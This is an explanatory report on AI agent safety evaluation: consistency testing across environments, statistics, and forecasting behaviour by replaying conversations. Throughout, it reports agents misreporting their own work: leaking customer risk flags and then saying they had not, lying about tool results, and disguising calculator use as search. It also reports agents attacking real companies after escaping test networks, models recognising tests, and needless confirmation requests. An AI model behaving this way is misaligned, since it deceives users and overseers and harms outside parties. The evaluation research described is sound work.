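Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It then planned more continuous monitoring, better tools for investigating incidents, stricter checks on the companies that build its tests, and further training of its models on the kind of behaviour Mythos 5 showed when it published the package. Checking every route to the internet before a test would take less work than any of these measures, and would have caught the misconfiguration whichever model was running.

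AISI now requires a justification for internet access in each test. It is adding detailed network controls to its simulated networks, real-time monitoring that can block actions, and checks that tasks can be solved as intended. It is also auditing past tests. These changes address both the internet access and the faulty prompts, but they could make the tests less like a real attack. AISI originally allowed internet access for that realism.

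Outside review has also expanded. AISI said it intended to have METR review its case. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate the Claude incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. In October, Anthropic offered six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk team, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports. Anthropic can't forbid publication under this arrangement, but it can ask METR to redact certain kinds of information.

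Security practitioners quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* disagreed about how much this access will achieve. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed it as the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said six people can't audit a leading AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

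METR's first review after that announcement, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was published on October 20 and did not yet use the new access. It relied only on Anthropic's internal report from August, so it can't confirm or refute Anthropic's account of why Claude attacked real companies. Doing that would require the transcripts and, ideally, access to the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

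## How can a team test consistency across environments?

A team that wants to compare environments first has to find out what each one actually contains, because in several of the 2026 incidents the network access in a test differed from what the testers believed. No settled standard covers the rest of the work. The best-practice guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, excludes agents because their reliability, scaffolds and sandboxes raise extra problems, though many of its practices still apply to them. A draft guide described in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, does cover agents, but NIST was still collecting comments on it in March 2026.

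### One change at a time

A team can proceed in six steps:

1. List every configuration in use, including those for unattended runs and individual customers. Read the settings from the running systems, since documents go out of date.
2. Write tasks that lead the agent into the risky situation, and fix the request, the starting data and the scoring rules.
3. Run all the tasks at least twice in one reference configuration, to see how much the results vary when nothing has changed.
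4. Change one part, such as the sandbox, and run the same tasks again. Then restore it and change the next part.
5. Score the whole trajectory and the final state of the environment in every run.
6. Test combinations of changes, including the exact combination that production uses.

For the database agent from earlier sections, a team might use the container without network access as the reference, then add a copy of the company network as the first change. If the agent then deletes protected records more often, network access is the likely cause. Both environments need the same data, though, because if only the second links customers to invoices, a rise in lost invoices may come from the data.

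The scoring rules matter just as much. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) scored identical model outputs on a set of maths problems using two different filters to extract the final answer. Measured accuracy was 23.2% with one filter and 56.6% with the other.

Step 5 is necessary because an agent's account can be wrong at several points in one run. In a joint evaluation by the Singapore and Korea AI safety institutes, a customer asked for a refund, and the agent noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags. It then sent the flags to the customer and reported that it had not revealed them (Baek, Noh and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). A scorer who read only the agent's reasoning or only its final report would have passed this run.

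Testing one part at a time is enough only if each part has much the same effect whatever the other parts are. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, checked this for task performance by running all 32 combinations of five scaffold parts, which included tool use, memory and self-review. With a small Llama model on a question-answering test, adding up the separate effects explained 91.6% of the variation between combinations. But tool use alone accounted for 70% of the total effect, so the high figure could hide a lot of interaction among the other parts. Adding self-review to a tool-using agent lowered its score by 0.072, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the 8-billion-parameter model and raised it by 0.072 with the 70-billion one. The result for the larger model comes from a single set of runs, but a team that had tried self-review only with the smaller model could easily have assumed that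 it would lower the larger model's score too.

### How many times to repeat a run

An agent that errs in 10% of its runs on a task has a 90% chance of passing a single run and a 35% chance of passing ten in a row. Scores can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 in its third. Some variation remains even when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, is set to zero. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 percentage points between whole runs of their benchmark at that setting.

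The right number of repeats depends on how small a difference the team needs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) measured coding agents on one task and estimated that detecting a model upgrade takes about 21 runs of each version, while telling two agents apart on the same model takes 39 to 113. The agents' ranking also reversed from one model to another.

If a team runs each of 50 tasks ten times, it gets 500 results, but they aren't independent, because three unusually hard tasks would affect 30 of them. The team should therefore average the runs for each task first and treat the 50 tasks as the sample. Running many tasks a few times each gives a better estimate of the overall harm rate, though repeating a few tasks many times is useful for checking whether the agent is reliable on those tasks.

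Some chance variation affects a whole batch of runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a small p-value from one run of each system can't establish that the systems differ. This is a little too strong, because with independent runs on hundreds of tasks, the usual calculation allows for chance within each task. But the calculation doesn't allow for a slow server or an unannounced model update that affects every task on the same day. Alternating between the two environments over several days reduces this risk.

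### Covering 36 combinations with 12

Suppose the company has four tool sets, three sandboxes and three scaffolds, which makes 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 configurations. Running 500 tasks once in each would take 18,000 runs. A covering array, a standard technique in software testing, is a smaller set of configurations that includes every pair of settings at least once. Here is one with 12 configurations. Each cell gives the scaffold to use with that tool set and sandbox.

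| Tool set | Closed container | Container with package registry | Copy of company network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock tools | Test runner | Chat product | Scheduled job |
| Database client | Chat product | Scheduled job | Test runner |
| Client and archive tool | Scheduled job | Test runner | Chat product |
| All forty tools | Test runner | Scheduled job | Chat product |

The table has no empty cells, so every tool set appears with every sandbox. Every row and every column contains all three scaffolds, so each scaffold also appears with every tool set and every sandbox. Covering all these pairs takes at least 12 configurations, because there are 12 pairs of tool set and sandbox and each configuration includes only one of them.

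The number of tests saved grows quickly as a team adds settings. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with four settings where nine tests are enough. Free programs such as ACTS and PICT can build larger sets of tests.

The 12 configurations leave out 24 of the 36, so they can miss a failure that needs three settings at once. Suppose the forty tools include one that erases backups, the agent can reach the backup server only through the company network, and only the scheduled job retries a command that times out. With all three settings, the agent could erase two sets of backups instead of one. The array includes each pair of these settings, but never all three together. If the company plans to use all three, the team should add that configuration as a thirteenth.

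According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, most of the software failures it studied were caused by one or two factors, and progressively fewer required a combination of three, four, five or six. NIST therefore considers testing pairs insufficient and recommends covering combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance. With only three factors, covering every three-way combination means running all 36 configurations. NIST's findings come from ordinary software, which usually fails every time the same conditions occur. An agent may fail in only one run out of twenty, so each configuration tested needs enough runs to reveal such a failure.

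### Comparing 500 tasks in two settings

Suppose the team runs 500 tasks once in the test setting and once in a production-like setting, and sorts them by result.

| | Safe in the test setting | Unsafe in the test setting |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in the production-like setting | 465 | 5 |
| Unsafe in the production-like setting | 20 | 10 |

The agent acted unsafely on 30 tasks in the production-like setting (6%) and on 15 in the test setting (3%). The ten tasks that were unsafe in both add equally to the two rates, so the difference depends only on the other 25:

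difference = (20 − 5) / 500 = 3 percentage points

standard error = √(20 + 5 − (20 − 5)² / 500) / 500 = 0.99 points

95% interval = 3 ± 1.96 × 0.99 = about 1.1 to 4.9 points

If the settings were equally safe, each of the 25 tasks would be equally likely to count against either one. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would then occur about 0.4% of the time, so the production-like setting is almost certainly more dangerous for tasks like these.

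The calculation works only if the team can match each result in one setting to its counterpart in the other. With just the two totals, the interval would widen to about 0.4 to 5.6 points. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) couldn't use paired tests because it recorded a result for each question but didn't link the results across conditions. Saving a task number with every run avoids this problem and takes almost no extra work.

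A small difference in rates can also hide a lot of change. If 20 tasks had been unsafe only in production and another 20 only in the test, both rates would be 6%, although 40 tasks had changed. Singh found this pattern when comparing two compressed versions of the same model on 1,000 maths problems. Their accuracy differed by 0.58 points, yet 9.1% of answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. Some changes happen by chance, so step 3 repeats the reference configuration. If 40 tasks also change between two runs of that configuration, the environment probably isn't responsible.

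### Why finding no difference doesn't show consistency

With only 50 tasks, the team might find two where the agent acts unsafely only in the production-like setting and one where it does so only in the test. The unsafe rate is then 2 percentage points higher in the production-like setting, with a 95% interval from roughly −5 to 9. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a rate 9 points higher in the production-like setting. The team has learned very little, and reporting that it "found no significant difference" would suggest, without good evidence, that the agent is about equally safe in both settings.

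In an equivalence test, the team tries to show that the difference is small. Before running it, the team chooses a margin, which *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) defines as the smallest difference of practical interest. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a difference larger than the margin in either direction. With the usual 5% error rate for each test, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

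In the 500-task example, the 90% interval runs from 1.4 to 4.6 points. The settings therefore fail a test with a margin of ±2 points but pass one with ±5. With the wider margin, the team could call them equivalent even though the harm rate doubled and the difference is statistically significant. *The Deterministic Horizon* has a milder version of this problem. It uses a margin of 5 points, the same size as the smallest effect it was looking for, and acknowledges that passing the test is compatible with such an effect.

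The margin should therefore depend on the harm. A margin of 2 points may be acceptable for sending unnecessary emails, but if an agent deletes protected records in 0.2% of test runs, the same margin would allow that rate to rise to 2.2%, eleven times as high. The team also has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise it can pick one that passes. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found that none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

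A tight margin takes many tasks. Singh gives this formula for the number needed:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d / m)²

Here d is the share of tasks whose result differs between the two settings, and m is the margin. With d at 5%, as in the example, and a margin of 2 points, n is 773. Singh intends this n to give an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero, but the actual chance is about 60% because random variation can push the result past the margin in either direction. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 restores the 80% and raises n to about 1,070. Halving the margin to 1 point then quadruples n to about 4,280. If the true difference isn't zero, the team needs even more tasks.

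#### Zero failures in 300 runs

When a test finds no harm, the number of runs determines an upper limit on the harm rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a value of p close to 3/n, known as the rule of three. With no failures in 300 runs, the rate could still be about 1%, so an agent that does 10,000 jobs a month could cause harm in about 100 of them. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

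The runs have to be independent and resemble production. Ten repeats of 30 tasks don't count as 300 independent runs if the team wants to know how the agent handles new tasks. When few runs reach a risky situation, the upper bound on the agent's error rate in such situations is also higher. If only 60 of 300 independent runs reach one, the agent could still err in up to 5% of such situations.

### Two institutes, two pipelines, the same 12 tasks

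In the June 2026 evaluation by Baek and colleagues, two teams built separate environments for the same tasks, which is rare. The Singapore and Korea institutes each designed six everyday office or customer-service tasks in which an agent could leak data without an attacker. In one, the agent has to summarise a meeting for outside guests without mentioning that its company is considering suing them.

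Both institutes ran all 12 tasks ten times with each of three agents, for a total of 720 runs. The report calls the agents A, B and C without naming their models. The institutes used the same scoring criteria and the same model as judge and simulated user, but their environments differed:

| | Singapore | Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Built in-house | Based on Inspect, AISI's testing framework |
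| Tools | Mock or local | Live or local |
| Simulated user | Takes turns with the agent | Answers when the agent calls an "ask user" tool |
| Limit | 60 steps | 150 messages |

The next table gives Singapore's result first and Korea's second. "Safe" means a run met every safety criterion that applied. "Not applicable" is the share of safety criteria that the judge couldn't apply because the agent never reached the relevant step.

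| Tasks | Agent | Safe | Correct and safe | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 51.7% / 56.7% | 16.7% / 15.0% | 2.1% / 12.8% |
| Singapore's six | B | 100% / 98.3% | 58.3% / 35.0% | 0% / 5.5% |
| Singapore's six | C | 55.0% / 47.5% | 23.3% / 26.7% | 2.4% / 6.2% |
| Korea's six | A | 46.4% / 40.0% | 21.4% / 20.0% | 3.0% / 4.6% |
| Korea's six | B | 60.0% / 52.9% | 36.4% / 31.7% | 1.8% / 8.6% |
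| Korea's six | C | 36.5% / 38.0% | 19.2% / 18.3% | 2.5% / 19.1% |

Both institutes found that B was the safest agent on both sets of tasks. In one of the clearest failures, a pushy customer demanded a supplier's name and prices, and A and C met only 43% to 58% of the safety criteria in either environment, while B met all of them in both. A company that wanted the agent least likely to leak data would have chosen B using either pipeline.

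On Korea's tasks, the institutes agreed even more closely than the table shows. Singapore's pipeline stopped 17 of its 180 runs at the step limit and left them out of the results. Korea had no such runs. If these 17 count as unsuccessful, Singapore's figures for correct and safe runs become 20.0%, 33.3% and 16.7%, compared with Korea's 20.0%, 31.7% and 18.3%.

The largest difference was in B's results on Singapore's tasks. B completed 35 of 60 runs correctly and safely in Singapore but 21 of 60 in Korea. Nearly all of its runs were safe in both places, so the gap comes from how often it completed the tasks correctly. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Grading errors could have contributed, because one wrong judgement can change the result of a whole run. Human reviewers disagreed with the judge on 3 of 408 criteria in Singapore's sample and 18 of 408 in Korea's.

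The environments probably account for much of the rest, but the evaluation can't show which of their features are responsible, because the institutes treated the differences as part of the design and changed several at once. One possible cause is how the agent reached the simulated user. In Korea, the agent had to decide to call a tool to learn anything more from the user, so an agent that didn't ask could easily have left a task unfinished. The Korean institute could test this by letting the user take turns with the agent and changing nothing else.

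The simulated user also made errors. In a flight-booking task, it confirmed a reservation that didn't exist and invented the flight numbers. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, mostly with B, it started acting as a second assistant and offered to do the agent's work. Baek and colleagues found that these runs usually recovered without affecting the scores. Even so, a team should check the simulated user's messages before attributing a difference to the agent.

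### When a run never reaches the risk

Baek and colleagues marked a safety criterion "not applicable" when the agent hadn't taken the step that made it relevant. For example, if an agent never sends an email, nobody can judge whether the email would have leaked a password. They left these criteria out of the safety score and separately reported the share of criteria marked "not applicable".

How a team counts criteria that don't apply can change a safety score considerably. In Korea's runs of its own tasks, C met 227 safety criteria and violated 56, and 67 didn't apply. Its safety score was 80.2%, which excludes the 67. Counting them as safe would raise the score to 84.0%, even though C had shown no safe behaviour in those cases. C demonstrated safe behaviour on only 64.9% of all 350 criteria. A team comparing two environments should therefore report all three counts for each.

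The judge sometimes confused these cases. In one run, the agent had to summarise a list of software issues and remove sensitive data, but it read only the titles. The judge praised this as an effective safeguard. The human reviewer marked the criterion as not applicable, since the agent had never seen the data it was supposed to remove.

#### Safe choice or inability to act

An agent can also reach the risky moment and do nothing useful there. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates this from a safe choice in agents that operate phones. The study collected 700 risky moments from real sessions in more than 130 apps and tested which action eight models would take next. In one case, the user wants to download a song and the screen shows a prompt for a paid subscription. Asking the user is safe, and tapping "subscribe" is unsafe. Tapping somewhere irrelevant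 does no harm, but it doesn't show that the model noticed the payment.

The main analysis covers the 684 moments that a program could score. The table gives the results for five of the models.

| Model | No harm | Safe choice | Unsafe choice | No useful action | Safe, when it made a choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.1% | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 90.5% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |
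| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.6% | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 75.4% | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 60.3% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 58.5% | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 20.2% |

AutoGLM made a safe choice a third as often as Opus, but a tester who counts only harm would find it almost as safe. It avoided most of the harm by failing to act, so it could cause more harm in an environment where the buttons are easier to find.

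Tang and colleagues also showed how a worse environment can make agents look safer. They removed the screenshot from 200 of the moments, leaving the models with only text. Across five models, the average share of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, but the share with no useful action rose from 35.3% to 77.0%, and safe choices fell from about 52% to 19%. A paired comparison that recorded only harm would have made the text-only environment look better.

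"No useful action" doesn't always mean inability. The program compared each action with one safe and one unsafe reference action, so it could reject a sensible alternative, such as asking the user when the safe reference was to tap "decline". Counting all 98 such requests as safe would raise AutoGLM's share of safe choices only from 19.0% to 23.5%. When the prompt allowed the models to act with less confirmation from the user, the share with no useful action rose from 38.0% to 51.5% for Opus but fell slightly for GPT-5.5. The study covers only the next action on Chinese Android phones, so it can't show whether an agent that did nothing useful would have caused harm a few steps later.

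### What to record about each run

A team may discover months after a test that the environment had a fault. A column in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, proposes recording every evaluation in enough detail to show whether a particular run used the faulty configuration. The list below combines the column's proposals with what the comparisons in this section require.

| Record | What it lets the team do |
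|---|---|
| Task number, run number, date and starting data | Pair results across settings and find effects of a particular day |
| Exact model version and safeguards, including any fallback model | Notice that a provider changed the model or a filter was off |
| Scaffold version, full prompt and run limits | Reproduce what the agent read and when it had to stop |
| Tool names, descriptions and versions, and whether each tool is a mock | Trace a changed call to a changed tool |
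| Permissions, credentials and approval rules | Determine which actions the agent could take |
| Sandbox version, permitted targets and measured network access | Find runs that could have reached a real system |
| Simulated user and judge, with their prompts and scoring rules | Score old runs again under new rules |
| Full trajectory, final state and reason the run ended | Separate safe choices from crashes, limits and inability to act |

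The network entry should come from a connection attempt made at the start of the run. A configuration file shows only what someone intended.

The team should record its scoring rules because a change to them can look like a change in the agent's behaviour. When Tang and colleagues applied the labels for the more permissive instructions to the same stored actions, the share of Opus's actions labelled unsafe rose from 8.5% to 32.0%.

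### Which changes call for a new test

A team should repeat the full comparison for each new model version. Results from the old model are a poor guide, since in *Identical Runs, Different Results* the same planned upgrade improved one agent more than twice as much as the others. A new scaffold also needs a full test, because the same scaffold can make one model safer and another less safe. So does a new permission or network route that lets the agent reach something it couldn't reach before.

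After a smaller change, the team can start by rerunning the tasks it is most likely to affect. If the team adds or renames a tool, it can rerun the tasks in which the agent might confuse that tool with another. If staff in a new country start using the agent, the team can translate the existing requests and compare the results for each original and its translation. If the team edits a rule in the system prompt, it needs to rerun at least the tasks that depend on that rule, plus a sample of the others in case the edit has side effects.

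A short test catches only large changes. If the harm rate rises from 3% to 6% and results change on 5% of tasks, the team needs about 430 paired tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. A quick 50-task check can still find an agent that has started deleting the wrong table, but passing it doesn't justify skipping the full test after a major change.

Some changes happen without the team choosing them. A provider may update a model under the same name, a connected service may change its error messages, or the agent may edit its own settings. The team can compare the recorded configuration with the running one every day. It can also rerun a small, fixed set of tasks on a schedule to catch changes that the record doesn't show.

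A fault in the test environment should also trigger a new test, even if the agent hasn't changed. SC Media recommends that contracts require outside testers to report such a fault when they find it during another customer's test, and to identify which earlier runs it affected. The team can then repeat only those runs.

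## How well do test results predict behaviour after release?

Checking whether a test predicts behaviour after release requires recording a forecast, releasing the model, and measuring the same behaviour in real use. This takes records of real conversations, which usually only developers have. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared forecasts with real use for ChatGPT. They all work at OpenAI, so the company was checking its own forecasts. Most of their evidence comes from chats, with one experiment on coding agents.

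### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. The method, called deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with GPT-5.2, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
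4. Fix the instructions for a grading model and have it count each kind of misbehaviour. The resulting rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same grader on real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compare.

For example, a user may have asked GPT-5.2 to look up train times. GPT-5.4 receives the same conversation up to that request and might claim to have searched when it hasn't. If 20 of GPT-5.4's 100,000 replies to replayed conversations contain such a claim, the forecast rate after release is 20 per 100,000.

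With this method, real use determines how often the model faces a risky situation, whereas in an ordinary test the designer decides. The resulting rate can therefore serve directly as a forecast. But the method regenerates only one reply per conversation and doesn't show how the user would have reacted to it. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

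The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Codex. The grader checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine involved dishonest or evasive conduct, such as inventing the result of a tool call.

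### Predicting whether a behaviour will become more common

OpenAI's existing tests include a set of difficult prompts, real messages that made earlier models misbehave, which cover nine of the 20 behaviours. Among those nine, the real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold from one release to the next in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

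Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concern extremist content. No model gave an unsafe reply to those prompts, so each comparison was a tie, which counts as wrong. Without extremist content, the simulation would score 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts 7 of 10. The ties are a weakness, because a test that every model passes can't be used to predict an increase. But the simulation's forecasts for extremist content were also uncertain, because they ranged from 0.7 to 1.9 per 100,000 replies, which is only a few replies in a sample of 200,000.

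Including smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

The researchers compared simulated rates for the old and new models, so an error that affects both rates equally cancels out. A forecast can therefore get the direction of change right even when its rates are wrong. The simulation correctly predicted that harassment would increase between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but it greatly underestimated the increase. The simulated rate rose from 28 to 39 per 100,000, while the real rate rose from 32 to 70.

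### Did it beat assuming no change?

The simplest forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had publicly registered the hypothesis that their GPT-5.4 forecasts would be more accurate than this baseline, but the data did not support it (one-sided p = 0.66). The simulation was closer than the baseline on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse.

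The table gives six of the behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
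| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best on lying about tools (first row), where the rate tripled and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. It did worst on calculator hacking (last row), in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation underestimated the rate of calculator hacking 21-fold, while assuming no change would have underestimated it about threefold. The scoring rule gives common behaviours more weight, so the good forecast for lying about tools roughly cancelled out the bad one for invented facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining loss.

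Two of the favourable summary figures are also less impressive when compared with the no-change forecast. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all forecasts. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a median error of about 1.5-fold for both the simulation and the no-change forecast. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, across three releases. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast. Some of these behaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that roughly separates the common ones from the rare ones will correlate well with the real rates.

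The researchers point out that the simulation did better on large changes, which matter most. It was closer than the no-change forecast on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, and on only 3 of the other 9. Developers mainly want to know about large changes, but nobody knows before the release which behaviours will change. Selecting those behaviours after the release also puts the no-change forecast at a disadvantage, since by definition it is off by at least 1.5-fold on every one.

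For release decisions, it is more useful to know how often predicted changes came true. The simulation predicted that eight behaviours would change at least 1.5-fold from GPT-5.2's real rates, with seven becoming less common and one more common. Five moved in the predicted direction. The other three (harassment, invented facts and calculator hacking) became more common, although the simulation had predicted large falls. Eight cases are too few to establish an error rate, but a team that relaxed a safeguard for each predicted fall would have been wrong in three of the seven cases.

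The simulation's rates were closer to the actual rates than the difficult-prompt estimates were for 6 of 9 behaviours (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmed, because they corrected an error in the difficult-prompt estimates after seeing the results. They also corrected a transcription error that had favoured their own method in the no-change comparison. The final forecasts date from April 20, 2026, after GPT-5.4's release but before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Only the first set of forecasts, from March 6, was completed before the release, and neither comparison was statistically significant with that set.

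### Where the largest errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model for different things, or because the simulation doesn't generate replies the way the product does. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The total error is then a product:

forecast / real rate = (own replay / real rate) × (forecast / own replay)

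Here "own replay" is the rate when GPT-5.4 continues conversations from its own release. These replays use the same model and kind of conversation as real use, so apart from chance, the first factor measures how far the simulated environment differs from production. The second factor measures the effect of the change in conversations by comparing replays of GPT-5.2's conversations with replays of GPT-5.4's.

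Suppose the real rate is 20 per 100,000, replaying the model's own conversations gives a rate of 10, and the forecast from older conversations is 5. The environment and the older conversations each halve the rate, so the forecast is a quarter of the real rate. If the forecast had been 20, it would have matched the real rate, but only because the older conversations doubled the rate after the environment halved it.

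For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from differences between the test and production environments. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's own, and say they have since fixed it. Tools may also have contributed, since calculator hacking requires a working browser. But tools can't fully explain the errors, because the forecast for lying about tools was accurate.

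The 21-fold error arose even though every conversation came from a real user. A company can therefore test its agent on real requests and get badly wrong rates if the test's scaffold or tools differ from the product's. Replaying the current agent's past work and comparing the resulting rates with the original ones, as Williams and colleagues did, would reveal this kind of error before the company relies on the test for a new model.

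The rate of a typical behaviour also changed more during a single release than between one release and the next, possibly because OpenAI updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during that time. The researchers conclude that using only the most recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts.

The comparison can't reveal errors in the grading. If the grader misses half of all deceptive replies both before and after release, the forecast looks accurate even though the true rate is twice the forecast. OpenAI had checked the graders earlier, but they still depend on the model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception.

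### Could the model tell a replay from real use?

A forecast could also be wrong because the model recognises the simulation as a test. To check for this, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete conversations and runs and classify each as a test or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated conversations.

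They also searched the model's reasoning for two other signs. Thoughts about how someone might oversee or grade it appeared in 0.12% of production conversations and in 0.84% to 76.0% of runs in the traditional tests. Explicit statements that the model was in an alignment test appeared in 0.018% of production conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in the two groups of alignment tests. In simulation, both rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in production.

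This is good evidence that replayed chats avoid the most obvious signs of a test. The traditional tests were easy to recognise because they included exam questions and requests to produce a file called solution.py. In most of the production chats mistaken for tests, users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

However, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations from its own release, so this comparison doesn't test whether a newer model would notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. A low recognition rate also doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast, since the forecast for calculator hacking was wrong for other reasons.

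### Replaying the work of coding agents

A chat reply often needs no tools, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one run. The result of each call depends on files and services that have changed since the run. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5 took over at the last turn. As in the simulated environments described earlier, a language model wrote the tool results, but it had four aids:

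- **The original run.** If GPT-5.5 makes the same call as GPT-5.4 did, the simulator can return the same result, including any failure of the service at the time.
- **The code as it was then.** A container holds the project's files from the time of the run, so the simulator can carry out commands that need no outside service and return their real output.
- **A database of past tool calls.** The simulator can look up what a particular tool's responses usually look like.
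- **Read-only access to services.** The simulator can check what a network request would probably have returned, without changing anything.

To measure realism, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 pairs of runs with the same beginning, one with a real ending and one with a simulated ending, and asked which was real. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid improved realism by itself, and combining them improved it more.

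#### Why realistic runs are not yet forecasts of harm

The 49.5% means that GPT-5.4 couldn't distinguish real runs from simulated ones. Another model or a person might do better, especially since GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, and the researchers spent eight rounds improving the prompts for both roles. More importantly, a simulation can look real even if the agent causes harm more or less often in it than in real runs. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong files in 1 of 1,000 real runs and never in the simulation. This difference would appear in so few pairs that the judge's score would hardly change.

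In a second, more relevant test, GPT-5.4 replayed its own runs. The rates of misaligned behaviour were close to those in real internal use, and OpenAI describes the differences as "just about, within error bars". This supports the simulator, but replaying a model's own runs is the easiest case, because GPT-5.4 will often repeat the calls it made the first time, which lets the simulator copy the recorded results.

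Prediction is hard when a new model does something its predecessor never tried. The researchers acknowledge that the original run helps less in that case. If GPT-5.5 looks for a way around a blocked network, there may be no similar attempt in the old run or the database. To predict the escapes that preceded the Hugging Face attack, a simulator would have had to invent the flaws in the package service.

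Nobody has yet published a comparison between a forecast for a new agent and what that agent later did. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but Williams and colleagues don't report whether this came true in internal use. So far, the agent experiment shows only that a simulator can produce convincing tool results, which is necessary for forecasting harm but not sufficient.

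### Rare harms, new tools and outside checks

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. A harm that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, but would occur about ten times a day in a product with 100 million daily conversations. Many of the worst things an agent could do may be this rare, so developers still need tests that deliberately create dangerous situations.

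The evidence on new kinds of misbehaviour is also limited. The automatic search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but the researchers established this only afterwards, and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, they found no new kind of misbehaviour in production and conclude that none occurred more than about 3 times per 100,000. This estimate assumes that their search catches every kind that appears at least ten times in the sample. The calculator hacking result supports that assumption only weakly, because it is a single case tested in retrospect.

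Old conversations also can't include tools that were added later. If a company lets its support agent issue refunds for the first time, none of last month's customers will have tried to persuade it to issue one. The method therefore works best when a new model replaces an old one in an otherwise unchanged product, and it provides little evidence about how an agent will behave with new permissions.

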